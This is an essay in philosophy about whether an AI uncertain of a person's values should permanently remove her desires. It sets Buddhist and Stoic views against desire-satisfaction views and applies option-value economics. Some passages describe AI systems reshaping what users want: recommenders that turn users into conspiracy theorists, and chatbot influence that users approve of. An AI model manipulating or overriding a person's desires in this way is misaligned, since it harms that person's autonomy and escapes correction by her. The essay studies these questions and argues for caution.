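# Should an Uncertain AI Avoid Irreversibly Removing a Person's Desires?

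## Removing a desire, and why the choice is hard for an uncertain AI

Philosophers disagree about what a person's desires are worth. On one long-standing view, people do well to the extent that they get what they want. On another, best known from Buddhism, wanting causes much of people's suffering, and they do better by wanting less. This disagreement matters in practice to anyone designing an AI to help people, because such an AI might one day be able to remove a desire as well as satisfy it. A person who has lost a desire may also have lost the motive to complain about its removal.

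Suppose Ruth, who is forty-one and answers the phone at a dental practice, has wanted to sing opera for a living since she was nineteen. She auditions for choruses every spring, but none has ever taken her. The ambition makes her miserable. She cannot sit through a performance without envy, and she has turned down two promotions to keep her evenings free. Some weeks she wishes she had never wanted to sing, and other weeks she thinks the ambition is the best thing about her. She asks an AI for help without saying what kind. The AI could help her fulfil the ambition, suppress it for a month, remove it permanently, or leave it alone. If left alone, the ambition might fade by the time she is fifty, or it might get worse. The other three options should be compared with the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened to Ruth and her desires if the AI had done nothing.

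In a second version of the case, the AI cannot remove the ambition alone. Any removal would take all or nearly all of Ruth's desires, including her desires about what to want. She would still be able to see, remember and do sums, but she would not want to sing, visit her sister or have her old desires back. She would have lost her standpoint, meaning the desires, values and judgements from which a person can find a change bad and be moved to say so.

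Direct removal of either kind is hypothetical. Present AI systems change what people want mainly by talking to them and by choosing what they see. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a toy example of how choosing what someone sees could change what they want. Bob does not want a recommender system to show him conspiracy theories, so the first one is worth −100 points to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100 points to him. A system that scores each step by what Bob wants at that step has a positive total by the third, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time pursue something close to this objective.

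The evidence from chatbots is more modest. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user came to want afterwards. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than the baseline. This bears on Ruth's case because it makes a user's approval at the time poor evidence that the influence was harmless.

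Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that designers cannot stop AI from shaping preferences and should limit how it does so. That seems right for conversation and recommendations, where Ruth can answer back, close the page or change her mind next week. An AI that removed her desire directly would not have to overcome any of these forms of resistance.

### What a desire is, and what it is to lose one

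According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act. On this theory, Ruth wants to sing professionally if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring that about. Rival theories identify the desire with, for example, her pleasure when she seems to be getting the thing, its appearing good to her, or her attention repeatedly returning to the reasons for having it. These features usually occur together, so the choice of theory rarely matters, but an intervention might separate them. Suppose that afterwards Ruth no longer has any inclination to apply for auditions but still weeps when the radio plays Verdi. Her desire is then gone according to the action-based theory but not the pleasure-based one. It seems safer to follow the holistic theories, on which having a desire means having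 enough of these features, and to speak of removal only when few of them remain.

Desires are also connected. Ruth's desire to sing is intrinsic, since she wants to sing at least partly for its own sake, while her desire for a slot at next week's audition is instrumental, since she wants it only as a means. Instrumental desires arise more or less automatically from an intrinsic desire plus a belief about what would serve it, so if the AI deleted only the desire for the slot, it would probably return. For most of the day, her ambition is a standing desire, present but inactive while she books fillings. It becomes occurrent, or active, when something triggers it.

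Course notes from Pomona College explain terms that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order one. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's doctor, who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients but has no wish to take the drug, has a second-order desire without the volition. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to act on the craving. The "wanton" addict has the craving but no view about whether to act on it. Ruth in a bad April resembles the unwilling addict. Total removal would leave her with less than the wanton, who still wants things.

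However, Ruth may want to be rid of the ambition only as a means to something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, second-order desires are typically instrumental. If she wants the ambition gone only because it hurts, she wants the pain to stop, and a place in a chorus might stop it just as well.

Several different things could happen to Ruth's ambition. Satisfaction changes the world to match it, as when a chorus hires her. Suppression leaves it in place as a standing desire but stops it from moving or troubling her for a time. Desire removal means she no longer has it at all. Persuasion and gradual adaptation can have the same result, but they work differently. A friend who talks Ruth out of opera offers her reasons, which she can weigh and reject. In adaptation, her wants shrink over the years to fit what she can get, perhaps without her noticing, though she or her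 sister has time to notice. Direct removal provides neither reasons for her to weigh nor years in which someone could notice the change.

### Two accounts of what desires are worth

An authority account holds that what a person wants largely settles what is good for her or how others may treat her. The best-known form is the desire-fulfilment theory of well-being. Heathwood (2016) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on this view, getting what one wants is good in itself and not getting it is bad in itself, and that most adherents would add that both matter more the stronger the desire. The economist John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Much of the support for this view comes from the intuition that no one could benefit Ruth by giving her things she does not care about and never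 will.

A craving account holds that some or all desires are sources of suffering that give no one a reason to satisfy them. Heathwood mentions the Buddhist form, on which well-being lies in the extinction of all desire, as one objection to the desire theory. But a craving account can also apply to only some desires. Someone could think that Ruth's ambition is a craving of this kind and that her affection for her sister is not.

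Not every authority account condemns removal. Some desire theorists assess a life by adding up its fulfilled desires and subtracting its frustrated ones. If no chorus will ever take Ruth, her ambition contributes mostly frustration, and removing it improves the total. Heathwood concedes a similar difficulty about adaptation. Someone who trims his wants to fit his predicament ends up with everything he wants, which seems unfortunate, but the theory may be unable to count it as a misfortune. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that the adding-up view implies a stranger could improve your life by addicting you to a drug and then supplying it every morning. He thought it better to count only global desires, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. Ruth's ambition is plausibly one of these, so removing it looks far more serious on a global version of the theory. Removing all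 her desires looks bad even on the adding-up view, provided the rest of her life goes tolerably, because it also removes the fulfilments.

### Why watching Ruth does not settle it

An AI cannot avoid this choice by inferring what Ruth wants from her behaviour alone and doing that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone does not determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into conduct with whatever biases she has. The observer sees only the resulting conduct, π = p(R). For any π and any R, some planner makes the equation true. Ruth's conduct therefore fits a woman who values singing and pursues it imperfectly, a woman who values the exact opposite and reliably gets it wrong, and a woman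 who values nothing (R = 0) and whose planner would produce the same conduct whatever she valued.

They argue that preferring the simplest explanation of her behaviour does not help, because one of the simplest is that she values nothing. Asking her would not help either, if her answers count as more behaviour to interpret. The AI needs what they call normative assumptions about what she values or which of her actions are mistakes, and it cannot get these from any amount of observation. More detailed models of human error reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it. The model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) allows for false beliefs and a bias towards the near future, but a few observed actions often still fit several sets of preferences.

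The AI has to choose between the two accounts when it responds to Ruth's twenty years of auditions, whether or not its designers meant it to. If her desires have authority, the auditions are evidence of what matters to her, and her misery is a downside of pursuing it. If her ambition is a craving, the auditions are a symptom.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI in any case. The dominant practice, which they call "preferentist", treats people as approximate maximisers of preference satisfaction, takes maximising expected utility as the standard of rationality, and counts an AI as aligned when it satisfies the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They argue instead that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values cannot be traded off on a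 single scale. A ranking that puts opera above promotion records Ruth's conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

Preferences also change. When Ruth's preferences change because she has learned something, an AI could aim at what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach doesn't work when her preferences drift, when she sets out to become a different sort of person, or when she adapts to hard conditions, because her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones.

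Their alternative is to align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant, using standards that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant does not presume to know what someone values or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice, and it leaves room for the person's values to change without manipulating them. This helps with Ruth up to a point, because it counts against an AI deciding by itself that she would be better off without opera. But respecting her autonomy in this way already gives her desires considerable authority, and someone who accepts the craving account might prefer an assistant modelled on a good abbot.

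### The argument for caution

The case against permanent removal by an uncertain AI rests on five premises.

1. The AI is uncertain whether Ruth's desires carry authority.
2. If they do, removing her ambition is a grave loss, and removing all her desires a graver one.
3. Nobody could undo the removal, or nobody would ask for it to be undone.
4. Evidence that arrives later could change the decision.
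5. Ruth can afford to wait.

The conclusion is that for now the AI should help her, suppress the ambition for a while, or leave it alone. An AI that waits can still remove the ambition next year, having lost the time between, whereas an AI that removes it and then learns better is stuck. (Economists have a measure of what such waiting is worth, quasi-option value.)

Anyone already convinced of one of the two accounts, as Harsanyi or a strict renunciant would be, rejects the premise of uncertainty. Desire theorists who add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones can deny that losing a hopeless ambition is a grave loss. People who expect that a good enough record of Ruth's mind would allow the desire to be restored, or that her sister could ask for this on her behalf, deny that the removal is irreversible. Carroll and colleagues give grounds for doubting that later evidence would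 settle the question. Defenders of the craving account dispute that waiting is acceptable, because it prolongs Ruth's misery.

How strongly the third premise supports the argument depends on the version of the case. If Ruth lost only her ambition, she would keep her other desires and her judgement, and she might be appalled when she read her old diaries, but if she lost all her desires, she could not be appalled. This is a problem for any test that consults the person afterwards. Kanwal and Tran would allow an AI's policy only if the person, judging from her final preferences, would not much prefer that things had gone otherwise. Removing all of Ruth's desires would pass this test because she would have no preferences left, though their separate limits on manipulation might still rule it out. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let its overseers or users correct it, has a similar weakness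 if Ruth is the only person in a position to correct the AI.

The doubt about later evidence comes from a case close to hers, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. By the desires he starts with, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would be steadily unhappy by the desires he would have at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which desires to judge by. They find that each either rewards influence the person may not want or is so cautious that in many settings the AI isn't allowed to act at all. They suspect that no definitive standard exists.

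If they are right, an AI could know everything about Ruth's possible futures and still not know which Ruth to believe. But the premise requires only that evidence bearing on the choice could turn up, not that there be a definitive standard for making it. That evidence might be quite ordinary. A chorus might accept her, or she might spend a month with the desire suppressed and either sleep well for the first time in years or find everything flat.

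## The case for ending desires that cause suffering

Someone who accepts a craving account would find Ruth's case easy. They would say that an AI able to end her ambition should do so, because it has hurt her for more than twenty years and suppressing it for a month would only interrupt the hurt. The fullest statements of this view are Buddhist. Two Greek schools partly support it, and since 1998 there has also been an argument for it in analytic philosophy that needs no religious premises.

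### Craving, and what remains without it

In his first discourse, the Buddha taught four truths. The first is that ordinary life involves suffering (*dukkha*, which also covers milder dissatisfaction). The second is that suffering originates in craving (*taṇhā*, literally "thirst"). The third is that suffering ends when craving ends, and the fourth is that a path of conduct, meditation and understanding leads there. He named three cravings: for sensual pleasure, for existence and for non-existence. Ruth's ambition resembles the craving for existence, since she longs to be a singer and not only to sing. In a bad April, she wishes she had never wanted it. That wish might itself be a craving for non-existence, which many modern teachers take to include the urge to be rid of painful states.

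*Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts* (Framarin and Harris, 2021) describes how pleasant feeling leads to craving, craving to clinging, and clinging to more suffering, so getting what one craves feeds the process. The poet Aśvaghoṣa compared pleasures to firewood on a windblown fire. Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk, likened his distress at losing praise and fame to that of a child whose sandcastle has collapsed.

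If they are right, a place in a chorus would not cure Ruth for long. She would enjoy the first night and then want a solo, or dread the end of the contract. This seems too strong as a claim about all desires, because plenty of people get the job they wanted and stop thinking about it. The claim is more plausible for ambitions to be somebody, which have no obvious stopping point, and Ruth's may be one of those.

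Buddhists accept some kinds of wanting, and Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, calls it an oversimplification to think they condemn it all. Pali, the language of the early texts, has another word, *chanda*, for a wish to do something, which can be wholesome. The usual example is a monk's wish to practise. This helps with the old puzzle that anyone who wants to stop wanting seems bound to fail. In one canonical dialogue, a brahmin raises the puzzle with the monk Ānanda, who asks whether the brahmin had wanted to come to the park that day and whether the wish subsided once he arrived. Webster also recounts a modern exchange in which Wayne Alt argued that the desire to end desire disappears when it succeeds. John Visvader replied that eliminating particular desires achieves nothing while the "desiring mind", the ignorance that keeps producing them, survives. If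 Visvader is right, an AI would achieve nothing by deleting one of Ruth's ambitions and leaving the rest of her mind as it was.

Framarin and Harris, drawing on the work of John Taber, report that the philosopher Dharmakīrti explained how the Buddha could act without desires by saying that he acts from compassion. Compassion is not a desire if "desire" means a motive that rests on error, such as the belief that something is permanent or belongs to a self. If "desire" means any motive, compassion is a faultless desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics in Indian Buddhism*, awakened people act from lovingkindness, compassion, joy and equanimity. Their lives can also be pleasant. In one discourse the Buddha says that he can sit motionless for seven days at the peak of pleasure, and asks whether he or King Bimbisara lives more pleasantly.

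According to the action-based theory of desire, the Buddha had desires, because he spent forty-five years teaching out of compassion. Buddhist texts therefore support ending Ruth's ambition if it rests on error, but they give little support to removing all her desires, which would take away her affection for her sister along with her envy. Removing them all might even leave her indifferent, which Buddhism treats as a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists indifference, attraction and aversion as the three "poisons" that keep people suffering, and closely connects indifference with ignorance.

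### Epicurus and Epictetus

Before discarding any desires, Epicurus sorted them. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides them into natural and empty, and the natural ones into those that are necessary (for life, for bodily ease or for happiness) and those that are merely natural. Empty desires come from false opinion and have no limit. An ancient note on his *Principal Doctrines* gives the desire for crowns and public statues as an example. Bodhi College's *Early Buddhism and Epicureanism* quotes the question he wanted people to ask of every desire: what will happen to me if I get this, and what if I don't? Ruth might answer that success would bring a modest wage and late trains home, and that failure would leave her with a sister, a job and a radio. If thinking this through weakened her ambition, it was probably empty, and she could lose it and still enjoy singing.

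Alwood (2025), in *Epicurus and the Buddha on Desire*, argues that both men advocated eliminating desires selectively, as gardeners weed so that healthier plants can grow. *Aristotelian vs. Buddhist eudaimonia* (2020) points out that *nibbāna*, the Buddhist goal, resembles Epicurus's *ataraxia* in that both are a freedom from disturbance that does not depend on external goods. Aristotle, by contrast, thought many of the things people ordinarily desire were worth desiring.

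The Stoic Epictetus gave stricter advice in the second chapter of his *Enchiridion*, or handbook. He says that someone who misses what he desires is unfortunate, and someone who meets what he is averse to is wretched. The student should therefore withdraw his aversion from everything outside his control, such as illness, poverty and death, and direct it at his own faults. He should suspend desire entirely "for the present", because wanting things outside his control will disappoint him and he is not yet ready to want the right things properly. He may still pursue and avoid things, though lightly and with reservations. This is much closer to suppressing Ruth's ambition for a month than to removing it, because the student expects to desire again when he can do it better. He also imposes the suspension on himself.

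### Fehige's argument

The philosopher Christoph Fehige reached a more radical conclusion without a theory of craving. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that how good a world is depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He holds this assumption in earnest. In *Preferences*, the volume that contains the chapter, Fehige and Wessels (1998) say they believe that welfare is all about preferences.

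He then argues that creating a preference and satisfying it does no good. Suppose we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Kate has gained a satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favour. If we had given her the pill without painting the tree, she would have gained a frustrated preference, which is bad. Fehige concludes that having no preference is exactly as good as having a satisfied one, and that both are better than having a frustrated one. He calls this view antifrustrationism.

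Suppose Ruth's ambition has a strength of 10 and a probability *p* of fulfilment. On the adding-up view, success counts as +10 and failure as −10, so keeping the ambition is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Removing it is worth 0, which is better only if *p* is below one half. An antifrustrationist scores success at 0, so keeping the ambition is worth −10(1 − *p*), which is less than 0 unless success is certain. If Ruth has a 90 per cent chance of joining a chorus, keeping the ambition is worth +8 on the adding-up view but −1 on the antifrustrationist view, which therefore favours removing it. The same reasoning applies to everything else she wants, so for an antifrustrationist, a life with a single frustrated desire scores lower than a life with no desires.

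However, Kate's pill creates a desire, whereas the AI would delete one that Ruth already has. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the underlying idea that interests give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to create them. Ruth's ambition already exists, so it gives us a reason to satisfy it, and deleting it wouldn't do that. Whether deletion cancels that reason depends on whether a desire still counts once the person has lost it. If Ruth at thirty wanted to be singing at fifty and isn't, then on a theory that counts past desires, her earlier desire is frustrated whether or not the AI deleted it in between. To favour removal, an antifrustrationist has to count only the desires that people still have.

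Ruth may also want nobody to interfere with her ambition. Zinke considers a similar case in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*. Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice, longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so a parent who wants her preferences satisfied should try to change them, perhaps by encouraging her to paint or introducing her to punk. If Ann also has a second-order preference against such interference, Zinke proposes changing that preference first, so that removing her desire to be a pop star doesn't violate it, though many people will think this is cheating.

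Zinke accepts that pursuing satisfaction in this way has strange consequences. A "preference adjustment machine" could delete all of Ann's unsatisfied preferences and give her the strongest possible preference for whatever happens to be true, such as the number of fish in the Amazon being even. Antifrustrationists can reject the new preferences because they think extra satisfied preferences add no value, but that gives them no reason to reject deleting the unsatisfied ones.

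### Permanence as a merit

On the craving account, a removal that might wear off is worse than a permanent one, just as a malaria treatment is worse if the fever may come back. If Ruth's ambition returned after a quiet year, so would the envy and the turned-down promotions. Delaying the removal would also prolong her suffering.

Early Buddhists argued at length about whether an arahant, a fully liberated person, can relapse. In the *Kathāvatthu* (*Points of Controversy*), a Theravāda collection of debates traditionally dated to the third century BCE, the Theravāda debater says no arahant can, while his opponents say some can. The later commentary on the text identifies these opponents with several rival schools, including the Sarvāstivādins.

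The debater first points out that his opponents grant that a "stream-enterer", someone at the first of four stages of awakening, can't fall from that stage. It would be odd, he says, if an arahant, who has abandoned more of the passions, were less secure. Second, he asks what a relapse would arise from. The opponents answer that an outbreak of lust comes from a latent tendency to lust, but then have to admit that an arahant has no latent tendencies left. He compares the arahant's passions to a palm tree cut down to a stump, which will not grow again. The opponents cite a discourse in which the Buddha lists five things that cause a "temporarily liberated" monk to decline, among them fondness for work, talk, sleep and company. The debater replies that an arahant has no such fondness. We have this exchange only from the winning side, and the Sarvāstivādins later developed a more careful position,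 which distinguished six kinds of arahant and held that only the highest could not fall.

The two parties disagreed about whether liberation was secure, but both assumed that security was desirable, and neither regarded the possibility of falling back as a safeguard. If an advocate of caution praised a change because Ruth's old desires could return, both parties would regard that possibility as a defect.

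This explains why permanence can count as a merit, but it helps an uncertain AI less than it seems to. Permanence increases the benefit if the craving account is true and the loss if it is false, so it isn't evidence that the account is true. The debater also had a particular reason to be confident, because liberation destroys the tendencies that produce craving. An AI that deleted Ruth's ambition would leave those tendencies in place. Opera might never trouble her again, but she might become just as miserable about watercolours, and then she would have lost opera permanently without lasting relief from her suffering.

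### Who may do the removing

The Buddhist sources mostly describe a person ending her own craving. Webster writes of a "self-initiated transformation of consciousness". According to a verse in the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of the Buddha's sayings, no one can purify another. Tibetan teachers often quote a later verse, which says that Buddhas free people by teaching them, not by washing away their faults with water or removing their suffering by hand. Epictetus made a stronger claim, that not even Zeus could overpower a person's faculty of choice.

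Others may help end a desire, sometimes quite forcefully. In the *Udāna*, another early collection, the Buddha's half-brother Nanda wants to leave the monastic order because he keeps thinking of a beautiful woman at home. The Buddha takes him to a heaven, shows him five hundred nymphs and guarantees him their company if he continues to practise. Nanda practises for the nymphs until the other monks mock him as a hireling. Ashamed, he goes off alone, reaches liberation and no longer wants the nymphs or the woman. The Buddha replaces one desire with a stronger one, knowing that the second will go too. But Nanda could have left at any point, and he did the final practice himself.

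The best textual support for removing another person's desires comes from Śāntideva's *Training Anthology*. It concerns the bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to become a Buddha for the benefit of all beings. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Śāntideva writes that a bodhisattva fails if he does not strive to stop all beings' present and future suffering. He must even cause a small pain when that prevents a great one. Read alone, this passage would seem to oblige an AI that had taken the same vow to remove Ruth's ambition as soon as it could.

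The verses about self-purification treat outside removal as impossible, so they do not settle whether it would be wrong. The Buddhist diagnosis of craving counts more heavily against outside removal. If craving grows from a mistaken view of things, the cure is to see them correctly, and deleting Ruth's desire would not help her do that. Epicurus, too, treated empty desires by correcting the opinions behind them. An AI that followed any of these teachers would argue with Ruth, set her exercises and perhaps show her the accounts of a touring opera company. An account of craving concerned only with suffering could still support deletion, but it would be a modern view supported by only part of the tradition.

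### Is a life without desires as good as a fulfilled one?

If a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, as antifrustrationism holds, then a woman who sings for thirty years, watches her nieces grow up and gets everything she wants is no better off than Ruth after all her desires are removed, when she sits in a chair with her memory and ability to do arithmetic intact. Most people will find this impossible to believe, and critics have raised related objections for years. *Antifrustrationism*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists eight critiques. *Is God Our Benefactor?* (Karlsen, 2013), which is sympathetic to the doctrine, argues that if antifrustrationism is the correct theory of welfare, God cannot have benefited anyone by creating them.

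One reply is to accept the consequence. When someone asked the Buddha's disciple Sāriputta how *nibbāna* could be happiness if it contained no feeling, he said that the absence of feeling was what made it happiness. Antifrustrationists can add that denying their view has unwelcome implications. If extra satisfied desires are good for us, then Kate's pill benefits her, and Parfit's stranger benefits the person he addicts to a drug and reliably supplies. According to antinatalism.info's *Possible Preferences and the Harm of Existence*, Marc Larock argued that a person is harmed by missing out on new satisfied preferences as well as by having existing ones frustrated. He concluded that death is an infinite harm because it deprives a person of an endless series of new satisfied preferences.

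But one can reject Fehige's view without accepting Larock's. The obvious middle position is that some desires, such as Ruth's wish to see her sister, are worth having and satisfying, while others, such as a wish about the colour of a tree, are not. This position is difficult for a strict preference theorist to hold, because the distinction seems to appeal to something besides preferences.

Framarin and Harris offer Buddhists a better reply. They argue that the texts are compatible with the view that every satisfied desire is good in itself but that most desires do more harm, through pain, anger and further craving, than their satisfaction is worth. On this view, a fulfilled life would be better than an empty one if anybody could have it. The case for removing Ruth's ambition then depends on how much it harms and benefits her, which an AI would have to find out. There could be a very strong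 case for removing her ambition and a weak one for removing her affection for her sister. Removing all her desires loses most of its support, because a Buddhist who accepts this view no longer holds that an empty life is as good as any other.

### Whether aversion is the real target

Everything so far has assumed that frustrated desires are bad. Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, argues that desire theorists should give up this assumption. On what Kelley calls the frustration view, the only thing that is bad for you in itself is not getting what you want, while on the aversion view it is getting what you are averse to. Heathwood once assumed the frustration view, but Kelley lists Heathwood's more recent work among the precedents for the aversion view.

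Kelley's main example resembles Ruth's case. Jason has always wanted to be an architect and has trained hard for it, but has slowly realised that he will never be one. Suppose this doesn't bother him. He still wants to be an architect and can imagine how good it would be, but he understands that ambitions sometimes fail and expects to find other things to do. Kelley says that Jason has missed a benefit but nothing has harmed him, even though his failure initially seems bad for him. The intuition behind the desire theory is that nothing can be good for you in itself if you are indifferent to it. Kelley reasons in the same way that nothing should be bad for you in itself unless you have a negative attitude towards it.

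L. W. Sumner objects that the two views are the same, because wanting something just is being averse to its absence. Kelley replies with a variation on Sumner's own example. Someone who lives where it rains nearly every day might want a dry afternoon for her picnic, and be delighted to get one, without minding the rain. Kelley also borrows Timothy Schroeder's observation that if you desire Adam's punctuality, you are delighted when he arrives on time, whereas if you are averse to his lateness, you are relieved. I think these cases are enough to show that someone can have one attitude without the other, although Kelley's argument requires only that this be possible, and Kelley concedes that someone might think the two always occur together in practice.

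If Kelley is right, Fehige's ranking fails. Suppose Ruth's aversion to never becoming a singer has strength *a*, and that removing her ambition also removes the aversion.

| View | Success | Failure | No desire | Removal is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up satisfactions and frustrations | +10 | −10 | 0 | *p* is below one half |
| Fehige's antifrustrationism | 0 | −10 | 0 | *p* is below 1 |
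| Desire theory with Kelley's aversion view | +10 | −*a* | 0 | 10*p* is less than *a*(1 − *p*) |

If Ruth were like the untroubled Jason, *a* would be 0 and removal could never be better than keeping the ambition, however poor her chances. If the aversion were as strong as the desire, the answer would be the same as on the adding-up view. The AI might also remove the desire but not the aversion. Ruth would then be certain to fail, because she would stop auditioning, and she would still wince whenever anyone mentioned the opera.

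Defenders of these traditions can answer this, because none of the traditions aimed at desire alone. In his first discourse, the Buddha counts being with what one dislikes as suffering, along with not getting what one wants. Buddhists also count aversion as one of the three poisons. Epictetus drew something like Kelley's distinction when he called the person who misses his desire unfortunate and the one who meets his aversion wretched. A Buddhist can add that people who crave a thing come to hate being without it, so if an AI removed Ruth's aversion but left her craving, the aversion would return and the AI would have to remove it again.

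That prediction about Ruth could be wrong. An AI could test it by suppressing her aversion to failure for a month while leaving her ambition alone. She might fail her spring audition and sit through *Tosca* that evening without envy. If the envy returned as soon as the month was over, the Buddhist would have some evidence that the craving was producing it. This would hardly be proof, since a suppressed aversion might return anyway.

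## The case for preferring changes that can be undone

The AI could run that month-long test only while Ruth still had her ambition. Advocates of caution see this as a reason for the AI to wait, even if its best guess is that she would be better off without the ambition. They can draw on a result from environmental economics, which shows that someone who expects to learn more should sometimes refrain from an irreversible act even though its expected value is positive.

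### A result about land

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how uncertainty about a project's environmental costs should affect the decision to go ahead with it. The economist Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the argument in a simple form. A planner can develop a tract of land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and choose again in a later period. She does not yet know whether development will be better than preservation in the later period, but she will know by the time that period begins.

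Let *X* be the later advantage of development over preservation, which may be positive or negative. If the planner waits, she will see *X* and develop only if it is positive. From where she stands now, her later choice is worth E[max(*X*, 0)], the average of the good cases with zeros in place of the bad ones. If she ignores the fact that she will learn, she decides by the average of all the cases, and values the later choice at max(E[*X*], 0). It is always true that

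E[max(*X*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*X*], 0),

because someone who can see *X* can take the good cases and decline the bad ones. Mathematicians know this as an instance of Jensen's inequality.

Learning *X* doesn't help a planner who has already developed the land, since she has no choice left to make. So only waiting has this extra value, and an analysis that omits it is biased towards development. Fisher says that replacing uncertain benefits with averages may seem irrational, but that this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

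This argument doesn't require the planner to be averse to risk. The inequality would hold even if she were happy to bet her salary on a fair coin, because both sides are plain averages. So an AI's designers would not have to make it averse to risk, only able to account correctly for what it will learn later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. A planner who waits to find out can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. According to the chapter, this advantage requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the planner could never learn more, she would gain nothing by waiting.

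The result still permits irreversible acts. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote the original paper, in which irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) say the result is well established for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount developed. Economists have disputed whether it extends to choices of degree with less regular benefits, but Narain and colleagues argue that it usually does, with only rather special exceptions. Deleting Ruth's whole ambition is an all-or-nothing choice, so the dispute matters only if the AI could weaken the ambition by degrees.

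### Ruth's case in numbers

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure such things. Suppose the AI has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in the craving account of Ruth's ambition and 0.4 in the authority account. Removing the ambition is worth +10 a year, compared with leaving her desires alone, if the craving account is right and −10 a year if the authority account is right. Only the next two years count, and both count equally.

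Without further evidence, removal has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 a year. If the AI waits a year and learns which account is right, it will remove the ambition only if removal is worth 10, so the second year has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

| What the AI does | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the ambition alone for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removes it now | 2 | 2 | 4 |
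| Waits, learns nothing, then removes it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Waits, learns which account is right, then chooses | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Waiting and learning is worth 6, compared with 4 for removing the ambition now and 0 for never removing it. The AI therefore does better by waiting, even though it thinks the craving account is probably right and expects to lose 2 in the first year. If it considered only whether to remove the ambition now or never, it would remove it. Over ten years the difference between waiting and removing the ambition now would be much larger, 54 against 20, because the AI would give up one year of expected benefit and then act on what it had learned for nine. A high enough credence in the craving account would reverse the ranking.

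### Two measures of option value

Economists measure what the AI gains by waiting in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of keeping the choice open if the AI will learn more, minus the value of keeping it open if the AI won't. For Ruth, that is 6 − 2 = 4. The other measure is named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book on business investment treats the chance to invest later as something like a financial option. It is the value of the AI's best choice if it can wait and learn, minus the value of its best choice if it must act now or never. For Ruth, that is 6 − 4 = 2.

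Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, whereas the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the overall gain from being able to wait. An AI that has decided to leave Ruth alone this year gains 4 from learning. By waiting, it gives up an immediate removal worth 4 but keeps the chance of a later one, which would be worth 2 even if the AI learned nothing. Traeger calls this 2 the simple option value. The Dixit-Pindyck value combines all three amounts: 4 + 2 − 4 = 2.

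The two measures also require different decision rules. The AI should wait if the Dixit-Pindyck value is positive. If it uses quasi-option value, it has to add the simple option value and compare the total with the value of acting now. In Ruth's case, the quasi-option value and the value of immediate removal are both 4, so an AI that compared only these two would find them equal. Adding the simple option value brings the total to 6, so the AI should wait. Traeger recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for reaching a decision, and the quasi-option and simple option values for seeing how much of the gain comes from learning.

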